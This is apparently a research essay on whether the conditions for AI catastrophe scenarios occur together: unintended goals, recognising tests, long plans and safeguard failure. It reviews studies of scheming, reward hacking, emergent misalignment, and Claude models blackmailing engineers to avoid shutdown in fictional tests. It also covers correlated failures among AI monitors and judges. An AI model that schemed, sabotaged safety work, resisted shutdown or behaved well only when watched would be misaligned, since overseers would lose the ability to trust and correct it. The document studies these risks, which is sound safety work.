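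Research on whether larger models are better at recognizing tests has a similar problem. Chaudhary and colleagues, in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), used a probe to look for signs of recognition in models' internal activity. Across 15 models from four families, the signal grew steadily with size. The researchers left out the Qwen family, whose results did not follow the trend, because they suspected that its training data included test material.

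Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, applied a similar probe to 11 models from three families and put Qwen back in, at six sizes. In the Qwen 2.5 models, AUROC rose from 0.71 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.79 at 3 billion, dropped to 0.69 at 7 billion, and then partly recovered. In the three Gemma 2 models it fell with size, from 0.76 to 0.66 to 0.59. When Manek asked the Gemma models directly whether a prompt came from a test, accuracy also fell with size, from 77 per cent for the smallest to about chance for the largest. Two checks found no sign that the models had memorised the test material. Chaudhary and colleagues had used a newer generation of Gemma, so the studies don't directly contradict each other. But knowing a model's family isn't enough to assume that a larger version will recognise tests better.

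Analysts have tried to remove the effects of model size and release date from the correlations between benchmarks. Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, but warns that benchmarks covering a long period show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such data is largely a proxy for model size. Zhu reports that removing the effect of size from Kearns's data lowers the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Zhu's own analysis adjusted for release date instead, because developers seldom publish the size of leading models. The first factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, but that drop is very uncertain, and its interval includes zero.

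Considerable correlation thus remains among models of the same size or date. But two models released in the same month can differ in capability, so this doesn't show that the abilities depend on each other once capability is known. A closer test is whether anything besides a general score helps predict a model's result on a new benchmark. Zhu held out each of the four work-related benchmarks in turn. A model's average on the others accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in the held-out scores, and a three-factor description accounted for 81 per cent. This advantage disappeared with some prediction methods, but it suggests that benchmarks share a little more than a single score captures.

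Epoch AI's second component implies that, among models with equal general scores, one that is unusually good at one kind of computer work will tend to be good at others, and may be worse at advanced mathematics. Nayan and colleagues tested 15 links between different measures of evaluation awareness and found one that did not depend on model size. Models that were better at detecting tests were less resistant to changes in how a harmful request was framed (correlation −0.79). An analyst who conditions on a benchmark score, as some risk models do, can treat the remaining steps as independent only if links like these are too weak to matter.

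Even a complete profile of a model's abilities doesn't show how often its successes occur in the same run. Suppose a model completes a long plan in 70 per cent of runs and gets past the monitor in 70 per cent. By the Fréchet bounds, it could do both in anywhere from 40 to 70 per cent of runs. A short task might help with both, since the model has fewer chances to make a mistake and the monitor has fewer chances to catch it. A table with one score per model and benchmark can't show this overlap, because each score is an average over runs.

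In one experiment, Nayan and colleagues gave the same 8-billion-parameter model 2,587 pairs of prompts, with each pair framing a task as real in one version and hypothetical in the other. Under the hypothetical framing, outright refusals fell from 16.5 to 10.7 per cent, while the share of responses whose reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness rose from 1.7 to 3.9 per cent. The model was equally capable throughout, so the wording of the prompt caused both changes. To find such shared causes, a developer would have to record several prerequisites in the same runs of the same model.

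## Does one learned goal or disposition supply several prerequisites at once?

General capability mostly connects the second and third prerequisites, recognising tests and carrying out long plans. An unintended goal, the first prerequisite, might also supply test recognition and the fourth prerequisite, the failure of safeguards. Whether current models have such goals is disputed, and much of the evidence also fits the weaker claim that undesirable behaviours tend to occur together.

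### From one goal to several prerequisites

Suppose training leaves a model with the aim of raising one company's share price as far as possible over ten years. More money and computing power would help it do this, while retraining would get in the way, since the retrained model would no longer pursue that aim. The model therefore has reason to gather resources, avoid correction and behave well whenever its developers are watching. A model with the long-term aim of proving theorems would have the same reasons, because they hardly depend on what the aim is.

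In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) defines a scheming model as one that tries to score well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Carlsmith's summary, *New report*, lists three requirements. The model must understand that it is in training and what the training rewards. It must care about what happens after the current episode, the period over which training pushes it to do well. And it must expect a good score now to lead to more power later.

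If scoring well in training is a good way to gain power, then many long-term goals would lead a model to score well. The goals that produce good scores without scheming are much more specific. Training might therefore produce a scheming goal by chance and reinforce it because the scores are good. Or, once a model understands its situation, giving it such a goal might be the easiest way for training to raise its scores. Carlsmith estimates a probability of about 25 per cent that a model will scheme if it pursues goals, understands its situation, is somewhat better than humans, and was trained by standard methods on varied long tasks.

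That figure is the probability that a model seeks power and performs well in training largely for that reason, so it covers the first prerequisite and much of the second. An analyst who multiplied it by a separate probability of good behaviour in tests when building a fault tree would count much of the second prerequisite twice.

Some unintended goals would not have these effects, and the argument links the prerequisites strongly only for goals that reach beyond the episode. A model that cared only about its score on the current task would still have reason to look good to the grader, and Carlsmith notes that it might even try to escape for the sake of the score, but it would have little reason to worry about retraining next month. Another model might pursue a wrong goal without paying attention to how training works. It would meet the first prerequisite but might well reveal the goal in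 the first test that gave it a chance.

### Would good behaviour protect the goal?

The most doubtful step is the idea that a model can keep its goal by behaving well. Training continues to adjust the model towards higher scores after the good behaviour starts, and those adjustments may alter the goal too. The goal might survive if it were stored separately from the model's skills. But it may instead be what Carlsmith calls a "tangled kludge" of local rules, patterns of attention and impulses that the model also uses to solve tasks. Changing how the model solves tasks would then change its goal.

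Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with raising a further difficulty. Once a model behaves well whatever its long-term goal is, the content of that goal no longer affects its score. Training then does nothing to keep the goal fixed, and the model could drift from one scheming goal to another. A model that expected this would gain little by guarding its current goal. Scheming also puts the model at a disadvantage because it takes extra reasoning, and developers can increase that disadvantage by putting the model under time pressure.

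Carlsmith considers ways around the objection. Different AIs might have such similar values that it hardly matters whose goal survives, or they might cooperate despite their differences. A model might also value its own survival even if its other values changed. These versions of the argument don't require the goal to stay fixed, but some require a more particular kind of goal, which weakens the claim that almost any long-term goal would be enough.

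*New report* calls "messy" goal-directedness quite likely, and a messy enough model may have no single goal to act as a shared cause. This possibility matters for more than scheming. A habit of flattering graders and a habit of ignoring inconvenient instructions could have separate origins in training. The analyst would then need to estimate a probability for each habit and use experiments to find out whether they occur together.

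### Narrow training with broad effects

Some habits go together, to a degree that surprised researchers. In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned finished models, or trained them further, on computer code with security holes. The models then began to misbehave in matters unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, measured a similar effect at OpenAI by training a model to give bad medical advice. As intended, its score fell by 0.35 (on a scale from 0 to 1) on HealthBench, a test that uses criteria written by doctors, and by 0.30 on a professional version. But its score also fell by 0.36 on a general test of misalignment, 0.46 on a set of alignment questions and 0.27 on compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models. On average, the scores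 unrelated to health fell slightly more than the medical ones.

Jagadeesh and colleagues first rewarded a model for traits such as honesty and caution, then repeated the medical training on it. The medical scores still fell by 0.31 and 0.21, but the other three fell by only 0.08, 0.07 and 0.16. So a model can learn the narrow bad habit without most of the wider damage, depending on how developers trained it beforehand. It is less clear what in the earlier training helped, because the comparison model skipped that stage. Any long course of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, might have had the same effect.

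Reward hacking can also lead to other kinds of misbehavior. A model hacks its reward when it earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by making a program pass its checks without doing the job. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment in which they first taught models about such tricks and then trained them on tasks where the tricks worked. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, the models reliably learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, they also began to misbehave in other ways, including attempts to sabotage safety work. One faulty reward signal could thus contribute to both the first and fourth prerequisites, since a model that sabotages safety work may weaken the safeguards that should stop it.

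MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced the spread of misconduct with inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions openly ask for the bad behaviour. The model still practises the same misconduct, so the change of wording should not matter if practice alone caused the spread. The result makes more sense if training also teaches the model what sort of character it is playing, since cheating on request implies much less about a character than cheating against the rules.

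The persona selection model, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah proposed in 2026, is a general theory of this kind. On this theory, a language model learns from its training text to imitate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Training on bad advice might then move the model towards a character who also does other bad things. Wang and colleagues found internal patterns in models that correspond to toxic characters, and strengthening those patterns made the models misbehave across a wide range of tasks.

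A persona would be a shared trait because it makes several kinds of misconduct more likely at once, but it need not include a goal. A model playing a villain might give cruel advice and boast about seizing power without any plan that extends beyond the conversation.

Training a model to behave well in one area can also improve its behaviour in others. Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5 per cent of a model's training data with conversations about health, in which they rewarded beneficial behaviour. The model scored better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health than one given the same amount of ordinary training. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, and for avoiding deception in its written reasoning from 0.595 to 0.663. The behaviour they rewarded mattered more than the topics, because they found no significant improvement in a separate control that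 kept the conversations from a broader version of the training but rewarded only general helpfulness.

The gains are less convincing on deception than on cheating. The model trained on the broader data refused requests more often, and a refusal can count as good behaviour. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared only the cases in which neither that model nor the baseline refused. In those cases, the improvement on impossible coding tasks was still 0.218, but the improvement on scheming shrank to 0.002 and the score for avoiding deceptive reasoning fell by 0.003. Refusing may have been the right response in those tests, but there is little sign that the model became more honest when it did not refuse.

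### One factor, three factors or many?

In these experiments, researchers change something about a model and observe what else changes. Researchers have also studied behaviour with the same component and factor analyses they use on capability benchmarks.

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models in 904 scenarios that put them under pressure, such as a user who claims expert knowledge and insists that a sound criticism is wrong. The scenarios cover 37 behaviours, including honesty, manipulation and acceptance of shutdown, and an AI judge scored each response from 1 to 5. Across the models, 95.3 per cent of the correlations between behaviours were positive, with an average of 0.54. The first principal component accounted for 60.2 per cent of the variation, and the second for 7.8 per cent.

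Before their training experiments, Jagadeesh and colleagues looked for the same pattern in OpenAI's models and found a much weaker one. The average correlation was 0.107, and the first component accounted for 28.2 per cent of the variation.

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) made many versions of each of three models, using instructions, examples or further training to strengthen or weaken one trait at a time. They then scored these versions on other traits. Three factors accounted for about half the variation in the scores, and similar factors appeared in each model. One combines power-seeking with narcissism, risk-taking and flattery. Another contrasts kindness with punitiveness and spite, and the third combines honesty, cooperation and rule-based ethics.

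| | Models compared | What they were scored on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrova and Burden | 24 models from nine developers | 37 behaviours in one set of scenarios | First component: 60.2% |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | 13 models from OpenAI | 33 separate evaluations | First component: 28.2% |
| Hunter and colleagues | 73 to 89 altered versions of each of three models | 19 traits | Three factors: about half |

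Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Petrova and Burden compared leading companies' best products with cheaper models that had probably received much less safety training, and such a gap shows up in nearly every behaviour. Their general component also correlates at 0.72 with a broad index of capability, so capability could account for about half of its variance. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared models from one company, which leaves out differences between developers. Controlling for capability reduced their average correlation to 0.063 but left the first component's share almost unchanged, at 28.8 per cent.

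The tests also differ. A single AI judge scored all 37 behaviours in *Pressure Reveals Character*. Its scores agreed well with human raters' scores, but the judge and the humans seldom picked the same faults to explain a low score. If a judge's scores partly reflect its general impression of a response, they will be more strongly correlated across behaviours than the behaviours themselves are. The OpenAI evaluations came from many sources and used different formats and grading methods, so they share fewer errors of this kind.

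A little algebra shows that the OpenAI result is also a different kind of pattern. If every pair among k tests had the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variation would be

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k.

With 37 behaviours and a correlation of 0.54, this gives 55 per cent, close to what Petrova and Burden found. Their data look as if one broad influence affects nearly all the behaviours. With 33 evaluations and a correlation of 0.107, it gives only 13 per cent, less than half the observed share. The OpenAI correlations must therefore be very uneven, with some groups of tests closely linked and others hardly at all. Chance adds to the unevenness, because with only 13 models the first component would usually explain 15 to 21 per cent of the variance even if the tests were unrelated.

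Hunter and colleagues asked a different question. Each of their analyses starts from a single model, so differences between developers cannot produce a general factor. They also used varimax rotation, a standard way to make factors easier to interpret, which tends to split one broad factor into several narrower ones. The number of factors is also uncertain. Their statistical test supported three factors for two of the three models and four for the third, but only one or two when they included only the versions fine-tuned to strengthen a trait.

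The difference between these correlations greatly affects the probability of a threat scenario. If two prerequisites each have a probability of 0.2, a correlation of 0.54 gives a 0.126 probability that both hold, about three times the 0.04 for independent prerequisites. A correlation of 0.107 gives only 0.057. Correlations between average test scores are at best a rough guide to correlations between prerequisites, but they suggest using the higher correlation for a model from an unknown developer and something nearer the lower one for a new model from a company whose earlier models are well known.

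### The odd behaviour of self-preservation

Self-preservation is the main exception in *Pressure Reveals Character*. It is the only one of the 37 behaviours with a negative loading on the general component, which means that its score tends to fall slightly as the others rise. Petrova and Burden take this to mean that better-aligned models are less inclined to preserve themselves. But 5 is the best score on their scale, and if that holds for self-preservation too, the better-aligned models handled it slightly worse. The direction may not matter much, because the loading is only −0.113, so the general component accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in self-preservation scores.

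Hunter and colleagues also found that self-preservation belonged to none of their three factors, which counts against the models they tested having a coherent goal. According to the argument from long-term goals, a model that seeks power to achieve such a goal should avoid being shut down for the same reason, so power-seeking and self-preservation should rise together. Instead, power-seeking correlated with narcissism and claims to superintelligence, which looks more like a personality type than the pursuit of a long-term goal.

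Other changes did increase self-preservation. Fine-tuning models to claim that they were sentient raised it by roughly 1.10 standard deviations, and training them in rule-based ethics raised it by roughly 0.57. Neither change obviously gives a model a long-term project to protect. A model that has learned to talk like a conscious being may simply talk about death as people do.

However, these tests could easily have missed a real plan, because the models had little opportunity to work towards anything. Hunter and colleagues scored single responses of at most 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, and the smallest of their models answered without a separate reasoning stage.

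### How far does alignment training spread?

Good behaviour often doesn't spread as readily as the bad behaviour did in the experiment with insecure code. Anthropic found that some of its Claude models would blackmail engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down, and it traced most of the problem to safety training that had not carried over. That training consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, whereas the models in the scenarios were using software tools and acting on their own.

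Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a May 2026 summary of work by Kutasov and colleagues, describes several attempts to reduce a model's misconduct. Training on examples of good behaviour in scenarios very like the test reduced the rate only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the researchers rewrote the examples so that the model also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, produced the same improvement. These conversations were much less like the test, and the model trained on them also did better on a wider assessment. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

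Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement from the company's experience rather than the result of one experiment. It is compatible with the earlier findings, which show that some kinds of training generalise but that the most obvious kind, practising the right answer, may not.

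Other evidence concerns more limited generalization, within a single failure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten failures, such as deception and flattery, one at a time. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These results do not show that a method that reduces deception also reduces flattery.

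Hunter and colleagues directly measured how changing one trait in a model affects its other traits. The others typically moved by about a quarter as much, and not always in a helpful direction. For example, fine-tuning models to be more cooperative increased their willingness to comply with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations. Fine-tuning on examples had side effects only moderately similar to those of reinforcement learning (correlation 0.42), even when both targeted the same trait. If models had a single fixed character with a few adjustable dimensions, these side effects should have been more predictable.

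Part of the spread may come from losing earlier alignment training. In one of the models tested, Qwen3.5-9B, almost any fine-tuning moved the traits back towards the raw model, from before its developers had turned it into an assistant. A model could then get worse in many ways at once because its alignment training was wearing off. This can't be the whole explanation, since the raw version of Qwen3.5-9B had no such training to lose and still showed a similar pattern of side effects.

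Narrow training can also make a model look safer than it is. After training on scenarios that resembled the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests themselves. But according to Anthropic, it misbehaved in less familiar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models did. Such a model can do well in tests without any wish to deceive, because its good behavior is limited to situations like those in the tests. The developer is still misled, much as if the model had been hiding something.

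Misconduct can be just as selective. Betley and colleagues trained some models to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, and the wider misbehaviour also appeared only with that trigger. Tests without the trigger would not have revealed the misbehaviour.

### A coherent goal or a loose cluster?

On balance, these results suggest a loose cluster of behaviours rather than a coherent goal, at least in the models studied so far. Traits vary together in ways that resemble character more than strategy. The traits depend on the training method and sometimes on a word in the prompt. Self-preservation, which a long-term goal should produce, doesn't reliably accompany power-seeking.

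Most of the models in these studies misbehaved where researchers could see it. A model that was scheming successfully would score well on all 37 behaviours, and those scores would help to strengthen the general factor. The experiments can therefore show that loose clusters exist, but the lack of visible schemers is only weak evidence that there are none. It is stronger evidence for less capable models, which would probably fail to hide their scheming, and for tests based on records of real use, which models would find harder to distinguish from real use. Jagadeesh and colleagues had 16 evaluations based on such records. Their broadly trained model did better than the baseline on 14 of them, though by an average of only 3.6 percentage points, compared with 9.1 across all 53 evaluations.

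The distinction changes the probability of the four-part scenario considerably. The invented figures below keep every marginal probability at 0.2, and the third prerequisite independent of the rest. Among models with an unintended goal or disposition, they vary the chance of behaving well in tests and the chance that safeguards fail:

| Models with the unintended goal or disposition | Behave well in tests | Safeguards fail | All four hold |
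|---|---|---|---|
| No link to the other prerequisites | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0016 |
| Pursue a coherent long-term goal | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0096 |
| Misbehave openly | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0008 |
| Have learned to behave well only in situations like the tests | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0040 |

A coherent goal makes the scenario six times as likely as it would be if its prerequisites were independent. A disposition that shows openly halves the probability, because developers who see the misconduct in tests can act on it. Goertzel expected this negative dependence, and emergent misalignment is a good example of it.

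That advantage would disappear if even a few of the models with an unintended goal pursued it coherently. If one in ten did and the rest misbehaved openly, all four prerequisites would hold with probability 0.0017, and the coherent tenth would account for more than half of that probability.

The scenario in the last row does not require a coherent goal. Developers who train a model only on scenarios like their own tests can remove the visible signs of a bad disposition without removing the disposition. Their choice of training data is the shared cause, and in these figures the scenario is two and a half times as likely as it would be if the prerequisites were independent.

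## Do safeguards fail for the same reasons?

The four-part scenario treats "safeguards do not stop it" as one prerequisite, but a developer usually has several safeguards. The harm happens only if all of them fail, so each failure is itself a prerequisite. Suppose a monitor and a reviewer each miss 45 per cent of harmful attempts. If their misses are independent, about 20 per cent of attempts get past both, which matches the 0.2 in the earlier calculations. If they always miss the same attempts, 45 per cent get past both.

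Engineers originally asked this question about backup pumps, and it applies to AI safeguards because developers can build them separately from one another. But many AI safeguards fail as software does, because of flaws built into them rather than wear. Software engineers have studied whether separately built programs fail independently.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, which dates from the late 1970s, separate programmers write several versions of one program. All the versions run on the same inputs, and the system uses the majority answer. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 had two separately written programs controlling its slats and flaps. The expected gain in reliability was based on the assumption that the versions would fail independently.

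*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of another, heavily tested program. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

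If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed. Using students from two universities did not prevent shared failures, since each of the common faults that Knight and Leveson first examined involved programs from both.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, several programmers checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, but forgot that the angle could be 180 degrees as well as zero. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and a second program fail 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Programs that shared a mistake did not always fail together, however. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which went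 wrong in borderline cases. Each failed between 71 and 206 times as a result, but two or more of them failed on the same input only eight times.

In the published counts, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, and a pair of programs failed together on about 13. Adding a second version therefore cut failures by a factor of about 54. If the programs had failed independently, joint failures would have been 36 times less frequent, and a second version would have cut failures by a factor of nearly 2,000.

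The programs were short, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other applications. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

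Why would people who never spoke to each other fail on the same inputs? Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, gave a model in which some inputs are harder than others for any programmer. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input x. Two programmers working separately then both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

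P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The algebra is the same as for two pumps with an unknown failure rate, but here the variance measures how much the inputs differ in difficulty. The failures are independent only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a tenth of those and never on the rest. One program then fails with probability 0.001. Two fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, which is a hundred times what it would be if their failures were independent, but a tenth of the probability that one program fails. In the extreme case, every program fails on exactly the same inputs, and a second program adds nothing.

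In this model the coupling factor is the task itself, so keeping the programmers apart does not remove it. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programmers who use different methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the two methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. If no input were hard for both, they would never fail together.

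It is hard to know in advance whether two safeguards will fail independently, and tests may not settle it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates life-critical software needs. For example, if two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs, checking that they fail together only once in ten billion would take tens of billions of runs.

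Fixing the faults that tests reveal can make each version of a program more reliable, but it can also make the versions more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off. AI developers could face it too if they tuned all their monitors on the same collection of known incidents.

Cost used to limit N-version programming, but language models have made programs cheap to write, and people are again experimenting with many versions, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). But if one model writes all the versions, they may share that model's weaknesses.

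### Seven techniques and seven conditions

Dung and Mai ask whether AI safety techniques have separate weaknesses. Six of the seven techniques in their matrix have already come up: training on feedback from people, from another AI or from a weaker supervisor, debate, representation engineering and iterated amplification. The seventh is Scientist AI, a proposed kind of system that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals. Arranged by condition, their judgements are as follows:

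| Condition | Techniques that might fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to pay a high price for safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weaker supervisor, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models start pretending to have good goals early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weaker supervisor, representation engineering | – |
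| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weaker supervisor, debate | Scientist AI |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weaker supervisor, debate | – |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weaker supervisor, debate | – |
| Models apply safety training to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | – |

In total, 27 of the 49 combinations are possible failures, and three more are unclear. Dung and Mai based these judgements on arguments from the published literature, not on experiments. For example, they count debate as vulnerable to extreme capabilities because a human judge might eventually be unable to follow the arguments. They count human feedback as not vulnerable to collusion because it involves no second AI.

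The three kinds of feedback training, which share the most weaknesses, are also cheap and fit easily into current practice. Iterated amplification and Scientist AI cost much more. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness and might work well together, but nobody knows yet whether developers can combine them in a leading model. The cost row also differs from the others because a second technique can cover the first one's blind spots but raises the total cost.

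Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour a technique that fails in unusual conditions over one that fails less often but in the same conditions as the rest. The arithmetic can support this. Suppose an existing safeguard misses 20 per cent of harmful attempts. If a second safeguard also misses 20 per cent, and the correlation between their misses is 0.6, then 13.6 per cent of attempts get past both. If the second safeguard instead misses 40 per cent, but independently of the first, 8 per cent get past both.

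However, the matrix can't supply such correlations. An entry means only that the condition gives the technique a "non-negligible" chance of failing. Two techniques with the same entry could each fail in 5 per cent of cases where the condition holds, yet rarely fail together.

Dung and Mai are inconsistent about Scientist AI, as they are about iterated amplification: they count extreme capabilities as a weakness in the text but mark this as unclear in the matrix. They studied only techniques that shape a model through training or design, not monitoring or safety tests, so their results are more relevant to whether a model has an unintended goal than to whether safeguards stop it. They think monitoring and safety tests are promising extra layers because they work so differently from the techniques they studied.

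### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Developers increasingly use one language model to grade or monitor another, so researchers have measured how much different models' errors overlap. The rate at which two models agree is a poor measure of this overlap, because accurate models often agree by both being right. If two models are each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions.

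Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by counting only the multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent that random choice among wrong answers would have produced. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Pairs from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies.

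Not all of this agreement reflects a shared weakness, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and sometimes the test is at fault. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all missed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions. On a few of these, all or nearly all the models gave the same "wrong" answer because the test was flawed.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that subtracts the agreement one would expect from accuracy alone:

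similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The similarity measure is 0 for independent models and positive for models that agree more than their accuracy explains. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

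In the same study, nine models judged the answers of other models. They gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after an adjustment for accuracy. One Qwen model judged 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version (51 per cent against 41). A monitor with this bias would be most lenient towards models that make the same mistakes as it does.

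### How nine judges can be worth two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391.

To turn this into a number of votes, compare the noise in two averages. If k votes each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, their average has variance σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k. The average of n independent votes has variance σ² / n. The two are equal when

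n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, n is 9 / 4.128, or about 2.18. Adding more judges cannot raise n above 1/r, which is about 2.6 here. The panel's majority was right on 72.0 per cent of the pairs, hardly better than the best single model's 71.8 per cent. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached 94 per cent.

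Choosing judges from different companies did little to make their errors more independent, since pairs from the same family were only slightly more correlated than other pairs. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. People's errors also overlap, but less. Kohli estimates that ten human labels on the same kinds of question were worth four to six independent ones.

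Differences in how hard people found the items explained only about 7 per cent of the gap between 72 and 94 per cent. That doesn't rule out Eckhardt and Lee's explanation, because some items that people find easy may be hard for language models.

The figure of about two votes describes how well averaging cancels noise, not the chance that every judge fails at once, which is what matters when any one safeguard can stop the harm. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independence would predict far less than one. A typical single judge was wrong on about 325, so if one correct judge were enough, the panel would still have cut failures by a factor of about six. But at least one judge was wrong on 71 per cent of the items, so a safeguard that acted on any single objection could raise many false alarms.

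Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap even more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models was just 0.07. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised it from the equivalent of 1.9 independent votes to 3.8.

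That did not always make the panel more accurate. The three leading models scored 93.3 per cent by majority vote, while the mixed panel of eleven scored 91.5 per cent because the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. On a second set of questions about safety, where the leading models had a much smaller advantage, the mixed panel did best.

An average correlation can also hide a group that tends to fail together. Hossain and colleagues changed the answer key so that more of the errors fell on questions that one group of judges was already likely to get wrong together. The average correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the judges looked more independent, but their majority decisions became less reliable. Engineers who estimate one ratio for a whole group of pumps run a similar risk if two of the pumps share a room.

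If such correlations held for the monitor and reviewer that each miss 45 per cent of harmful attempts, the chance that both miss an attempt would rise from 0.20 to 0.22 at a correlation of 0.07, to 0.30 at 0.39, and to 0.34 at 0.56. The highest correlation would make the four-part scenario about 1.7 times as likely. These correlations are only a rough guide, because spotting harmful actions in a long record of work is a different task from choosing between answers.

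### When checkers rely on each other

Safeguards can also affect each other's behaviour. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of nine running on the same model, one as manager and eight as programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases while keeping costs below a limit that made this impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

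The teams' programs caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models. It was about 35 points for two versions of Claude Opus and 5 or less for the other two models. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A model's result on one task therefore poorly predicted its result on the other.

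Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists described in human bystanders in the 1960s. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, so they found fewer harmful results. When they did find one, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. The gap averaged 24 points across the models, but fell to 4 after adjusting for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. The evidence was weaker for the news task. The AI model that classified the agents' behaviour also knew how each run had turned out, which may have influenced its judgements.

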